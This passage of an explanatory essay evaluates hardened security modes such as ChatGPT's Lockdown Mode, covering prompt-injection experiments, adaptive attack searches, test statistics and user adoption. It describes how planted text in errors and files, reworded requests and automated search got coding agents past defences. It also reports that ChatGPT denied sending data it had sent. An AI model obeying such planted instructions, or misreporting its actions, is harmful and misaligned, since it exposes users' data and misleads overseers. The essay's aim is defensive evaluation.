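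The results also don't apply directly to hardened modes such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, because the restrictions in the experiment were text that the model had to interpret. A deterministic control on the same actions would have stopped the remaining attacks that used them. But it might have reduced utility even more, because software that blocks every change to file permissions also blocks the necessary ones, whereas the models allowed some legitimate requests.

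One restriction, a ban on retry loops dictated by an error message, stopped every such attack, and both models still completed all of the matching legitimate tasks. Ordinary work seldom requires an agent to repeat a failing step a hundred times on instruction, but attackers and programmers both want agents to read keys and contact servers. A mode's designers can therefore expect to add security with the least loss of function by restricting actions that only an attacker is likely to request.

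### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Fu and colleagues also attacked two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both agents resisted several attacks that spelled out a suspicious command, but several of those attacks worked when the researchers asked for the same action in vaguer, more technical-sounding language.

Most published tests use a fixed list of attacks, often ones that worked on older models. This makes a defence look stronger than it is, since its designers may have built it with those attacks in mind. A real attacker who fails will try something else. Even a little choice helps the attacker. In the original AgentDojo experiments, an attacker who could use the best of four phrasings in each case did about 10% better than one who always used the strongest single phrasing.

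In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave attackers more freedom. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

The researchers' main automated method for attacking agents was a search in which a language model wrote new versions of the planted text. Their software ran each version against the defended agent, and another model scored it from 1 to 10 by how close it came to the attacker's goal. The most promising versions went back to the first model, which used them to write the next round. The researchers also trained an attacking model by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts so that it produces more like them.

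One of the defences marks trusted text with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after any outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search. One of the four filters tested did somewhat better, limiting the search to a 71% success rate.

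More than 500 people entered a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and they collectively beat every challenge. In a set of scenarios that both the entrants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These rates don't measure the chance that a single malicious email will work, because the attackers refined their text over many attempts and the entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. Nasr and colleagues also gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. A high-risk user would want to know both, because a defence that takes a skilled team a month to break is more useful than one that takes an afternoon, even if both eventually fail.

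All 12 defences depended on how some model responded to text, so the study isn't evidence against deterministic controls. But an attacker facing a deterministic control will stop adjusting the wording and look for a channel the control doesn't cover, as the researchers did when they got data out of ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode on. A benchmark such as AgentDojo can't reveal such a gap in a commercial product, because its simulated inbox and bank have a fixed set of tools and lack the product's desktop app, link previews and package store. Lockdown Mode could have earned a perfect score on theft in such a test while the pop-up flaw was open.

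### What a clean record can prove

With an attack success rate $p$ of 1%, the earlier formula for repeated attempts puts the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts at

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

To keep that chance below 5%, $p$ would have to be about 0.05%, or one success in 1,950 attempts.

Showing that a mode is this good takes a lot of testing. Suppose testers make $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero, and the testers may just have been unlucky. The highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with the result is the one at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

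$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical *rule of three*, if $n$ trials produce no successes, the true success rate $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If 300 attacks all fail, the test therefore supports a claim that $p$ is below 1%. At a rate just under 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Supporting a claim that $p$ is below one in 1,950 takes nearly 6,000 attempts without a success.

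Small experiments support much weaker claims. In Fu and colleagues' test, the rule against retry loops stopped all 15 attempts on each model. The rule may well work every time, but 15 trials only put an upper limit of about 18% on its failure rate. That figure comes from the exact formula, which is better than the approximation for so few trials.

The rule of three doesn't apply to Apple's March 2026 statement that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. The statement resembles the result of a very large test in which no attack succeeded, but a field record fails to meet the rule's conditions in three ways.

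Nobody knows how many times attackers have tried to infect phones in the mode. If they tried 3,000 times and failed every time, their success rate is below 0.1%, but if they tried only 30 times, it could be as high as 10%. We can't infer the number of attempts from the number of people who use the mode, since most of them may never have been attacked.

Some successes may have gone unnoticed. Let $d$ be the chance that investigators detect a successful attack. If they have found none in $n$ attempts, the limit on the true rate rises to about

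$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}.$$

With 3,000 attempts and a 10% chance of detection ($d$), the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. Spyware that deletes its own traces lowers $d$, and an agent that obeys planted text may leave nothing that looks unusual.

Attackers also choose their targets. The Coruna exploit kit stopped when it detected Apple's Lockdown Mode, so phones in this mode escaped infection, and we can't tell whether the exploits would have worked on them. This protects the phone's owner, but only as long as attackers choose to skip phones in this mode.

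A lack of reported successful real-world attacks is some evidence that a hardened mode works. For Apple's Lockdown Mode, this evidence is weaker than the engineers' confirmation that the mode blocks particular exploits. For ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, it shows very little, because the mode is less than a year old and researchers have already demonstrated one way around it.

Laboratory tests have a similar limit. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so the value of a good result depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defense.

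### When the protection is worth the lost time

If a mode does work, whether someone should use it depends on how likely an attack is, how much harm a theft would do and how much work the mode hinders. The figures below are invented.

A consultant has a 2% chance each year of a theft through an AI agent, which would cost $500,000. A hardened mode would lower that chance to 0.2%. In expectation, the mode saves

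$$(0.02-0.002)\times \$500{,}000 = \$9{,}000$$

a year. The missing features cost the consultant two hours a week over 48 working weeks. At $50 an hour, that comes to $4,800, so the mode is worth $4,200 more than it costs.

Someone else with the same job and data faces only a hundredth of the risk, because no skilled attacker is interested in them. The mode saves this person $90 a year. If it also costs them $4,800 in lost time, they should leave it off. They would benefit only if it wasted less than two hours a year.

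In general, let $r$ be the yearly risk without the mode, $e$ the share of that risk the mode removes, $L$ the loss from a theft and $C$ the yearly cost of the missing features. The mode pays for itself when

$$e\,r\,L > C.$$

With $e = 90\%$ and the other figures as before, the break-even risk is about 1.07% a year.

The formula also shows how precise a measurement needs to be. If the consultant's risk is 2%, they benefit from the mode as long as it removes at least 48% of that risk. They don't have to know whether it removes 80% or 95%, only that it removes well over half. Their own risk is usually much harder to estimate, and getting it wrong can matter more.

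That risk depends heavily on the number of attempts. A yearly risk of 2% could come from two attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, and cutting $p$ to 0.1% would lower the yearly risk to 0.2%. If a determined opponent makes 100 attempts, the same cut lowers the risk from 63% to 9.5% and saves about $269,000 in expectation. The mode is therefore worth about thirty times as much to the person under sustained attack, though they still have a one-in-ten chance of losing everything the agent can reach.

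No monetary value for $L$ would capture some harms, such as a journalist's source going to prison because of a leak. In such cases, it is reasonable to use the mode even when the calculation comes out against it. Someone who turns on the mode only for confidential work might keep most of the benefit while losing much less time, provided they remember to turn it on.

### A test for a hardened mode

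A useful test of a hardened mode would run the same agent with the mode on and off, and keep everything else the same, including the model. Das and colleagues found that AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 34.67% of the time against GPT-4o and 4.95% against Claude Sonnet 3.7, with no added defence in either case. If a vendor upgraded the model between the two halves of a test, testers could mistake the upgrade's effect for the mode's.

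The attackers need to know what the mode blocks and have their own accounts to practise on. They should be free to use any route a real outsider could, including planted text, shared links and custom versions of the assistant. Both people and automated search should take part, since each may find attacks the other misses. The organisers should pay for successes and record how many hours each one took.

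An attack's success rate also depends on where the attackers plant their text. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the same malicious text in three places. It carried out the attack 8.9% of the time when the text was in a file, 35.6% when it was in a log of the program's activity, and 93.3% when it came back as an error after the agent's own action. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on two attack surfaces to check whether conclusions from one hold on the other. A test of an office assistant should therefore cover incoming mail, calendar invitations, shared documents, web pages and the responses of connected services.

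To count thefts, the testers can put a new random ten-digit number among the private files before each attempt. The attacker succeeds by telling them the number. Guessing it has a one in ten billion chance of working, so a correct answer proves that data got out, even if it left by a channel that nobody was watching. The testers should also log every outbound channel they know of, so that they can find out how it left:

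- web requests and domain lookups
- images that load in a reply
- windows opened by the app or browser
- messages, files and calendar entries written through connectors
- anything that reaches another user's account

Testers can't rely on the agent's own account of what it sent. In Check Point's February demonstration, ChatGPT denied sending anything. Testers should report false answers, deleted files and messages sent in the user's name separately from data theft, because a mode can prevent every theft and still allow all of these.

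The best tasks for measuring utility are the user's own. A firm could list everything its lawyers ask the assistant to do in two ordinary weeks, then repeat those tasks with the mode on and off. Two people could independently score each task on the scale that Snyder and colleagues used for websites: no noticeable difference, a changed experience but the same result, or failure to complete the task. If they also record the extra minutes, the firm has a figure for $C$.

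Suppose attackers make 600 attempts in each condition, and 120 succeed with the mode off and none with it on. The rule of three puts the success rate with the mode on below 0.5%. But this rule applies only to independent attempts, and attempts by the same team aren't independent, because a team that misunderstands the product may fail the same way 20 times. If 30 separate teams took part and none succeeded with the mode on, a more cautious estimate is that a new team of similar skill would have less than about a 10% chance of succeeding. A vendor should publish both figures, along with the size of the prizes and the time the teams had.

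The result would apply only to the version tested. For instance, a test of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode completed just before OpenAI added the HTML preview would have missed the pop-up flaw. The vendor would need to rerun at least the attacks whenever it adds a feature that can run code, load outside content or write to another service.

A large AI company could run an attack competition on this scale, given that Nasr and colleagues ran theirs with $20,000 in prizes. An individual journalist can't organise one, but can measure how much the mode gets in the way of work by keeping it on for two weeks and writing down every task that fails or takes longer.

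## Why few people turn such modes on, and what could change that

Apple, Google and OpenAI do not appear to have published usage figures for any of their hardened modes, so the evidence that few people use them is indirect. In *Experiencing Apple's Lockdown Mode* (2024), Mader, Eichenmüller and colleagues had "strong reasons to suspect a low adoption rate", based on their experience with at-risk users and the limited press coverage of the mode. Most iPhones (94.4%) run a version of iOS that includes the mode, so old phones don't explain low adoption.

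The closest published figures are for two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password. In 2021 only 4% of Facebook's monthly users had turned it on, according to MobileSyrup, and SecurityWeek noted that uptake was low even among likely targets. That September, Facebook began prompting more of those targets to join Facebook Protect, which combines two-factor login with extra monitoring for hacking. The Record's *1.5 million users joined Facebook Protect since September* reports that nearly 950,000 of the accounts that joined were new to two-factor login, so almost two thirds of these likely targets had gone without it until Facebook prompted them. People are probably less willing to turn on a hardened mode, because it removes features and two-factor login doesn't.

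### Not knowing about the mode, or not feeling like a target

People are unlikely to find Apple's Lockdown Mode by chance. The switch is at the bottom of the iPhone's privacy menu, and turning it on involves a long explanation, a second confirmation, a passcode and a restart. Based on interviews with democracy activists for a related, unpublished project, Mader and colleagues think many of the people the mode is for may never have heard of it.

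Others know that these protections exist but don't believe anyone would attack them. *Why wouldn't someone think of democracy as a target?* (2021) reports interviews with 28 people involved in US political campaigns. Such campaigns attract well-funded attackers, including foreign states. The obstacles participants described included doubt that they were targets, lack of time and fear of losing access to their accounts. Only those with security training used security keys. Price doesn't seem to be the main problem. IT Brew's *For political campaigns, even free cybersecurity is still a tough sell* (2024) describes campaigns' reluctance to adopt free protections eight years after a phishing email compromised the account of Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman.

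Activists may have more pressing worries than hacking. Mader and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Leah Namisa Rosenbloom in which only five of 50 Black Lives Matter activists expressed concern about hacking and flaws in their devices, the threats that Apple's Lockdown Mode addresses. They also cite research on activists in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which found that personal safety and daily survival could come before digital security.

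People can also find it hard to recognise their own risk. Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, reviewed 95 papers on at-risk users and identified ten factors that raise a person's risk. Some, such as having a relationship with the attacker, have nothing to do with fame or secret documents. An executive's assistant may be a target because of the executive's mail, yet see nothing in their own job that would interest a spy.

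Vendors' descriptions can add to the doubt. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer*, a reader quotes Apple's phrase "the very few individuals" and asks whether the foundation still recommends the mode. The trainer, Martin Shelton, instead takes Apple's sentence to mean that journalists may need the mode because of their work. The wording allows both readings, and a busy person will probably choose the one that requires no action.

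### What people expect to lose and what they do lose

One of Mader's team, a computer scientist who was not at high risk, used an iPhone in Lockdown Mode for three months in 2023 and kept a diary. The researcher had expected major functions to fail, but found that much of the time the mode "could as well not be active". Shelton uses it every day and notices no meaningful difference on a laptop. Both are technically skilled, so other people may find it harder. Still, their experience suggests that the warnings on the phone could put people off more than the restrictions.

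The losses that did occur came at bad moments. On a hike, the route map disappeared from a web page, and the researcher had to rely on a friend to navigate. Apple's Messages app refused to open PDF and Word files and hid their names, so the researcher couldn't tell whether a file was important. Opening one in Messages required turning off the whole mode, and the researcher doubted that a high-risk user who had to do this regularly would keep turning it back on.

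For journalists, a more important loss may be contact with new sources. The mode sometimes blocked texts between Shelton and unfamiliar numbers, which reduced spam but also blocked a few people Shelton wanted to talk to. Apple can't easily fix this by adjusting the rule, because a new source and an attacker both start out as strangers.

A hardened mode also gets blamed for faults it didn't cause. When an app failed to sell the researcher a transit ticket, Lockdown Mode seemed a likely cause, but other people had the same problem without it. Someone less persistent might have turned the mode off and concluded that it made the phone unreliable.

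Hebeisen (2022) predicted in *What Is Lockdown Mode for iOS and iPadOS* that most executives would refuse the mode if it hindered their work. The article offers no data, and Hebeisen's employer markets security software as a way to protect staff without such limits. But the prediction fits what the campaign workers said about lack of time.

### Lockouts and tools that don't fit

Fear of lockout mainly affects modes that protect the sign-in. It is reasonable with OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, since a person who loses every key loses the account. Google's Advanced Protection Program is less strict. According to Google's *Guard against targeted attacks*, members need a backup, which can be either a recovery phone number and email address or a spare key. Google makes extra identity checks when anyone tries to recover the account. Allowing recovery by phone and email probably makes people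 more willing to join, but an attacker who takes over both could try to use them to recover the account.

Employers' systems can create another obstacle. Apple doesn't let a device enrol in an employer's management system while Lockdown Mode is on, so a reporter who starts a new job may have to turn it off. Google's account programme lets only verified outside apps reach sensitive data. An administrator can add trusted apps, but an exception made for one endangered employee applies to the entire organisation.

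Turning on a hardened mode can also require other people to change their habits. A lawyer whose phone won't open PDFs in Messages has to ask every client to send them some other way, and the clients have to remember to do it.

### When the disabled features are the product

A phone in Apple's Lockdown Mode still makes calls, takes photographs and runs most apps normally, which is most of what its owner bought it for. But the features restricted in an AI agent may be the reason people use it. Many people want ChatGPT to research the live web, work in their accounts and send things for them, all of which its Lockdown Mode removes or limits. The mode is also incompatible with Developer Mode, which is for people who build or test their own connectors, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*.

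How much the missing features matter depends on the person's work. A lawyer who uploads contracts and asks questions about them will hardly notice the restrictions, while an executive whose agent books travel and answers mail would have to go back to doing nearly all of the delegated work themselves. In the earlier break-even calculation, the loss from missing features could be many times larger for the executive, even if both faced the same risk.

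The executive can also switch to another company's agent, which may have no hardened mode. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode might therefore keep the users with the least dangerous habits and drive away those whose agents read and answer email from strangers. No published study shows whether this happens.

### A setting that identifies its users

Apple's Lockdown Mode prevents web pages from loading their own fonts. A website can test whether a font loads, and a failure suggests that the visitor probably has the mode on. Vice's *Websites Can Identify If You're Using iPhone's New 'Lockdown' Mode* describes a demonstration by John Ozbay, head of the privacy company Cryptee, whose team wrote the test in five minutes. Websites also receive visitors' internet addresses, and Ozbay warned that a site could link an address to someone who uses the mode. In China, for example, that could draw attention to a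 dissident.

Apple can't fix this without weakening the protection. An Apple employee told Ozbay that the company had disabled web fonts deliberately. The employee doubted that it made sense to exempt individual sites, because attackers sometimes plant malicious code on sites their targets already visit.

Detection of a hardened mode doesn't always hurt the user. The Coruna exploit kit stopped running when it detected Apple's Lockdown Mode. But a government looking through a website's visitors for people worth investigating would be more interested in those who had it on.

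Ryan Stortz, a security researcher who uses the mode, told Vice that wider use would help high-risk users blend in. Suppose a website has 100,000 visitors, 100 of them high-risk users. Let $h$ be the number of high-risk visitors with the mode on and $o$ the number of other visitors with it on. The chance that a visitor in the mode is a high-risk user is

$$\frac{h}{h+o}.$$

If $h$ and $o$ are both 40, the chance is 50%, compared with 0.1% for a visitor picked at random. If 5% of ordinary visitors turn on the mode, $o$ rises to 4,995 and the chance falls to about 0.8%. That is much better for the high-risk users, but a visitor using the mode is still about eight times as likely to be high-risk as the average visitor. The signal disappears only if ordinary people are as likely to use the mode as high-risk people are.

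Stortz's reply is correct in principle, but it would require thousands of people to give up features to benefit strangers, while Apple tells most of them they don't need the mode. Wide use also does little for someone in a small group. If only one of a newspaper's 30 employees uses the mode, its popularity elsewhere won't hide that person from someone watching the newspaper's network.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode should be harder for a website to detect, because ChatGPT reads a stored copy of the page and the site's owner sees no request. An attacker who plants instructions and gets nothing back can't easily tell whether the mode blocked the theft or the model refused.

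Other people may still find out that someone has the mode on. Anyone looking at the screen can see the label beside the message box, including an official who makes a traveller unlock a laptop. OpenAI must also know which accounts have the mode on, and a government might try to force it to hand over that list. Mader and colleagues recommend letting users of Apple's mode choose how visible it is, because some want reassurance that it is working while others want to hide it. ChatGPT could offer the same choice for its label.

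### Pausing the protection

Letting people leave a hardened mode briefly is one way to keep them from abandoning it. ChatGPT already allows this, and Google seems to have been building a similar option for Android in mid-2026. Android Authority's *Google is making Advanced Protection easier to live with* (2026) describes a pause button that its reporters found in unreleased code and activated, though features found this way don't always reach the public.

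| Way out | What it turns off | When protection returns |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's exemption for a trusted website | Web restrictions on that site | When the user removes the exemption |
| ChatGPT's switch for one chat | The whole mode in that chat | When the user turns it back on, or in another chat |
| Android's pause, as found in July 2026 | All of the mode's device protections | Automatically after three hours |

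A timed pause helps because people forget to turn a mode back on. Someone who turns off Advanced Protection to install an app and forgets about it for a month is unprotected for about 720 hours. With one three-hour pause a week, they would be unprotected for about 13 hours that month, or 1.8% of the time.

That comparison assumes that attacks come at random times. But people pause a protection to do something it blocks as dangerous, such as installing an unknown app, and an attacker may have suggested the task. For example, a supposed source could ask a reporter to pause the mode and install a special viewer for a file. Text planted in ChatGPT could prompt the same mistake. The pause then covers very little of the month but includes the attack.

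Attackers may persuade more people to pause the mode than to turn it off, because "pause for three hours" sounds harmless. The danger isn't entirely new, since someone who agrees to a pause might also agree to turn the mode off. Android's pause would also lift the browser and USB restrictions for someone who only wants to install one app.

Letting users pause the mode is still worthwhile, because many would otherwise give up on it. Designers could make pausing safer by restoring only the function the user needs, as Apple does for trusted websites. They could also delay the start of the pause by an hour, which would be annoying but would give the user time to question an urgent request.

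### Who should have to make the choice

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's defaults can't reliably stop a determined data thief. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. Stuckey acknowledged that it reduces functionality but wrote that "the tradeoff is worthwhile" for people at elevated risk.

Both can be right, since most people are not the target of a determined thief. People still disagree about who should have to work out whether a particular person is a target.

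The argument for leaving the choice to users is that a hardened default would inconvenience people who would not have chosen it. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* puts ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a week. If Lockdown Mode were the default and took one minute a week from each of them, they would lose 15 million hours a week in total. Many would turn it off immediately, and some might learn to dismiss security settings in general. If only one vendor imposed such restrictions, it would also lose customers to its competitors.

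The argument against making these modes opt-in is that people who need them may not turn them on. Interviews with campaign workers and the Facebook figures suggest that The Next Web is too optimistic in assuming that the dissidents, journalists and executives who most need OpenAI's account protection are also the most likely to enable it. People can't make a good decision about a mode they have never heard of, or about a risk they believe only other people face.

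Users also depend on what the vendor tells them. In June 2026, OpenAI said on its help page that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", though its impact could grow. By October, OpenAI had replaced this with a description of prompt injection as "a known security risk" when an AI system processes untrusted content. A lawyer who read the page in June could reasonably have relied on it and left the mode off.

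People who turn on a hardened mode can overestimate its protection, just as those who leave it off may thus be too confident in the default. Mader's team found that Apple's Lockdown Mode blocked incoming contact details while the phone kept sharing its owner's name and photo automatically, which could expose someone who had given certain contacts an alias. In one conversation, the Messages app switched from encrypted messages to ordinary texts without what the researcher considered a clear warning. Similarly, a user may wrongly think that ChatGPT's mode prevents false answers or covers Codex.

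Success stories can encourage the same mistake. In early 2026, the FBI couldn't get into an iPhone it had seized from the Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson. The phone had Lockdown Mode on. Shelton credits the mode, while Mader and colleagues write that nobody can conclusively attribute the result to it. The case is a good reason to try Lockdown Mode, but it doesn't justify carrying a source's name across a border on a phone.

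Users may not be able to trust an indicator that the mode is on. Mader and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Jamf in which a phone appeared to be in Lockdown Mode but had none of its protection. Turning on a hardened mode may do nothing for a phone that is already infected, so anyone who suspects an infection needs an expert to examine the phone.

### What has raised uptake elsewhere

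Vendors can prompt the people they think are at risk. Apple has sent spyware warnings since 2021, and security researchers advise recipients to turn on Lockdown Mode. In Citizen Lab's *'Unprecedented' Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert*, John Scott-Railton calls the warnings a "big improvement" in getting people to seek help. Nobody has published how many recipients then turn on the mode. Apple also sends the warnings after it detects signs of an attack, so they may come too late to prevent the first one.

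Facebook's experience suggests that earlier prompts can work. More than 1.5 million accounts joined Facebook Protect in about three months, although some of their owners knew it would soon become compulsory. An AI company would find it harder to choose whom to prompt without studying its users' conversations, which dissidents in particular might resent. It could instead mention the hardened mode to everyone who connects a mailbox, since the agent then gains access to both private data and strangers' messages. One prompt at that point would be enough. Apple's mode produced so many trivial notifications that Mader's researcher found them irritating, and people who learn to ignore notices may miss an important one.

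An administrator can enrol people who don't recognise their own risk. Google gave security keys to all 85,000 employees in 2017 and later reported no successful phishing attacks against their accounts, according to The Next Web. Nearly 400 journalists kept the Panama Papers investigation secret, though many had little experience with secure tools. Mader and colleagues attribute the journalists' success to convenient software, encryption by default, good human support and a sense of community. Neither group gave up as much functionality as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode requires, but both cases suggest that preparation matters. An administrator who assigns the mode should first find out which connectors the person needs and make sure someone can help when a task fails. Freelancers and dissidents usually have no administrator, so they would need similar help from a trainer or a support organisation.

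The highest enrolment figures come from making protection mandatory. SC Media's *Facebook to mandate high security program for politicians, journalists* reports that over 90% of users enrolled in Facebook's limited test of a requirement, which also simplified enrolment and added customer support. A later update to Gleicher's *Expanding Facebook Protect To More Countries* (2021) says the programme had more than 9 million members by May 2022. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the code contributors who received its two-factor requirement in 2023 complied. Requests for help with two-factor login fell overall, which the company credits largely to earlier research and design work. GitHub gave people 45 days to prepare, then let them postpone for up to one more week. That postponement is safer than letting users pause a hardened mode because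 it can happen only once.

If a vendor made a protection mandatory for 100,000 high-risk users and matched GitHub's 95% success rate, about 5,000 would still not comply. TechRadar's *Facebook Protect and 2FA is about to become the rule* warned that at-risk users who ignored the prompts could be locked out. For an activist during a crackdown, losing an account might be as harmful as having someone break into it.

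These results also come from a measure that lets people keep using the product as before. The same is true of OpenAI's requirement that individual members of its cyber programme use Advanced Account Security. Members have a strong reason to comply because they get models that most people can't use, and the stricter sign-in doesn't affect how those models work. OpenAI has not published how many members complied or left. Requiring journalists to use ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode would be very different, because it would remove features they may be able to get from another company the same day.

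Apps could also adapt to users in a hardened mode so that fewer tasks fail. Android already lets apps check for Advanced Protection, but there is no public count of how many change their behaviour when it is on. A mail service could offer an AI agent in hardened mode a read-only copy of the mailbox instead of refusing the connection. Because telling a service that the mode is on also makes the user stand out, an agent should tell only services the user has approved.

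The most reliable remedy is to make restrictions that barely inconvenience users the default, because then nobody has to know about them or choose them. OpenAI did this when it removed the pop-up permissions from ChatGPT's HTML preview for everyone. The browser experiment by Snyder and colleagues suggests that there are many features users would hardly miss. EFF would like Android to extend its HTTPS rule, which covers Chrome, to everything on the phone.

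A vendor could use its hardened mode to find more restrictions that could become defaults. If people in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode often turn it off to get live browsing, the block on live browsing should remain optional. If they almost never turn it off because of a blocked download or a missing image, OpenAI could try the same restriction on a small share of ordinary accounts and see whether anyone complains. It could collect these counts without reading any conversations. Once a restriction is the default, website operators who detect it also can't use it to identify people at risk.
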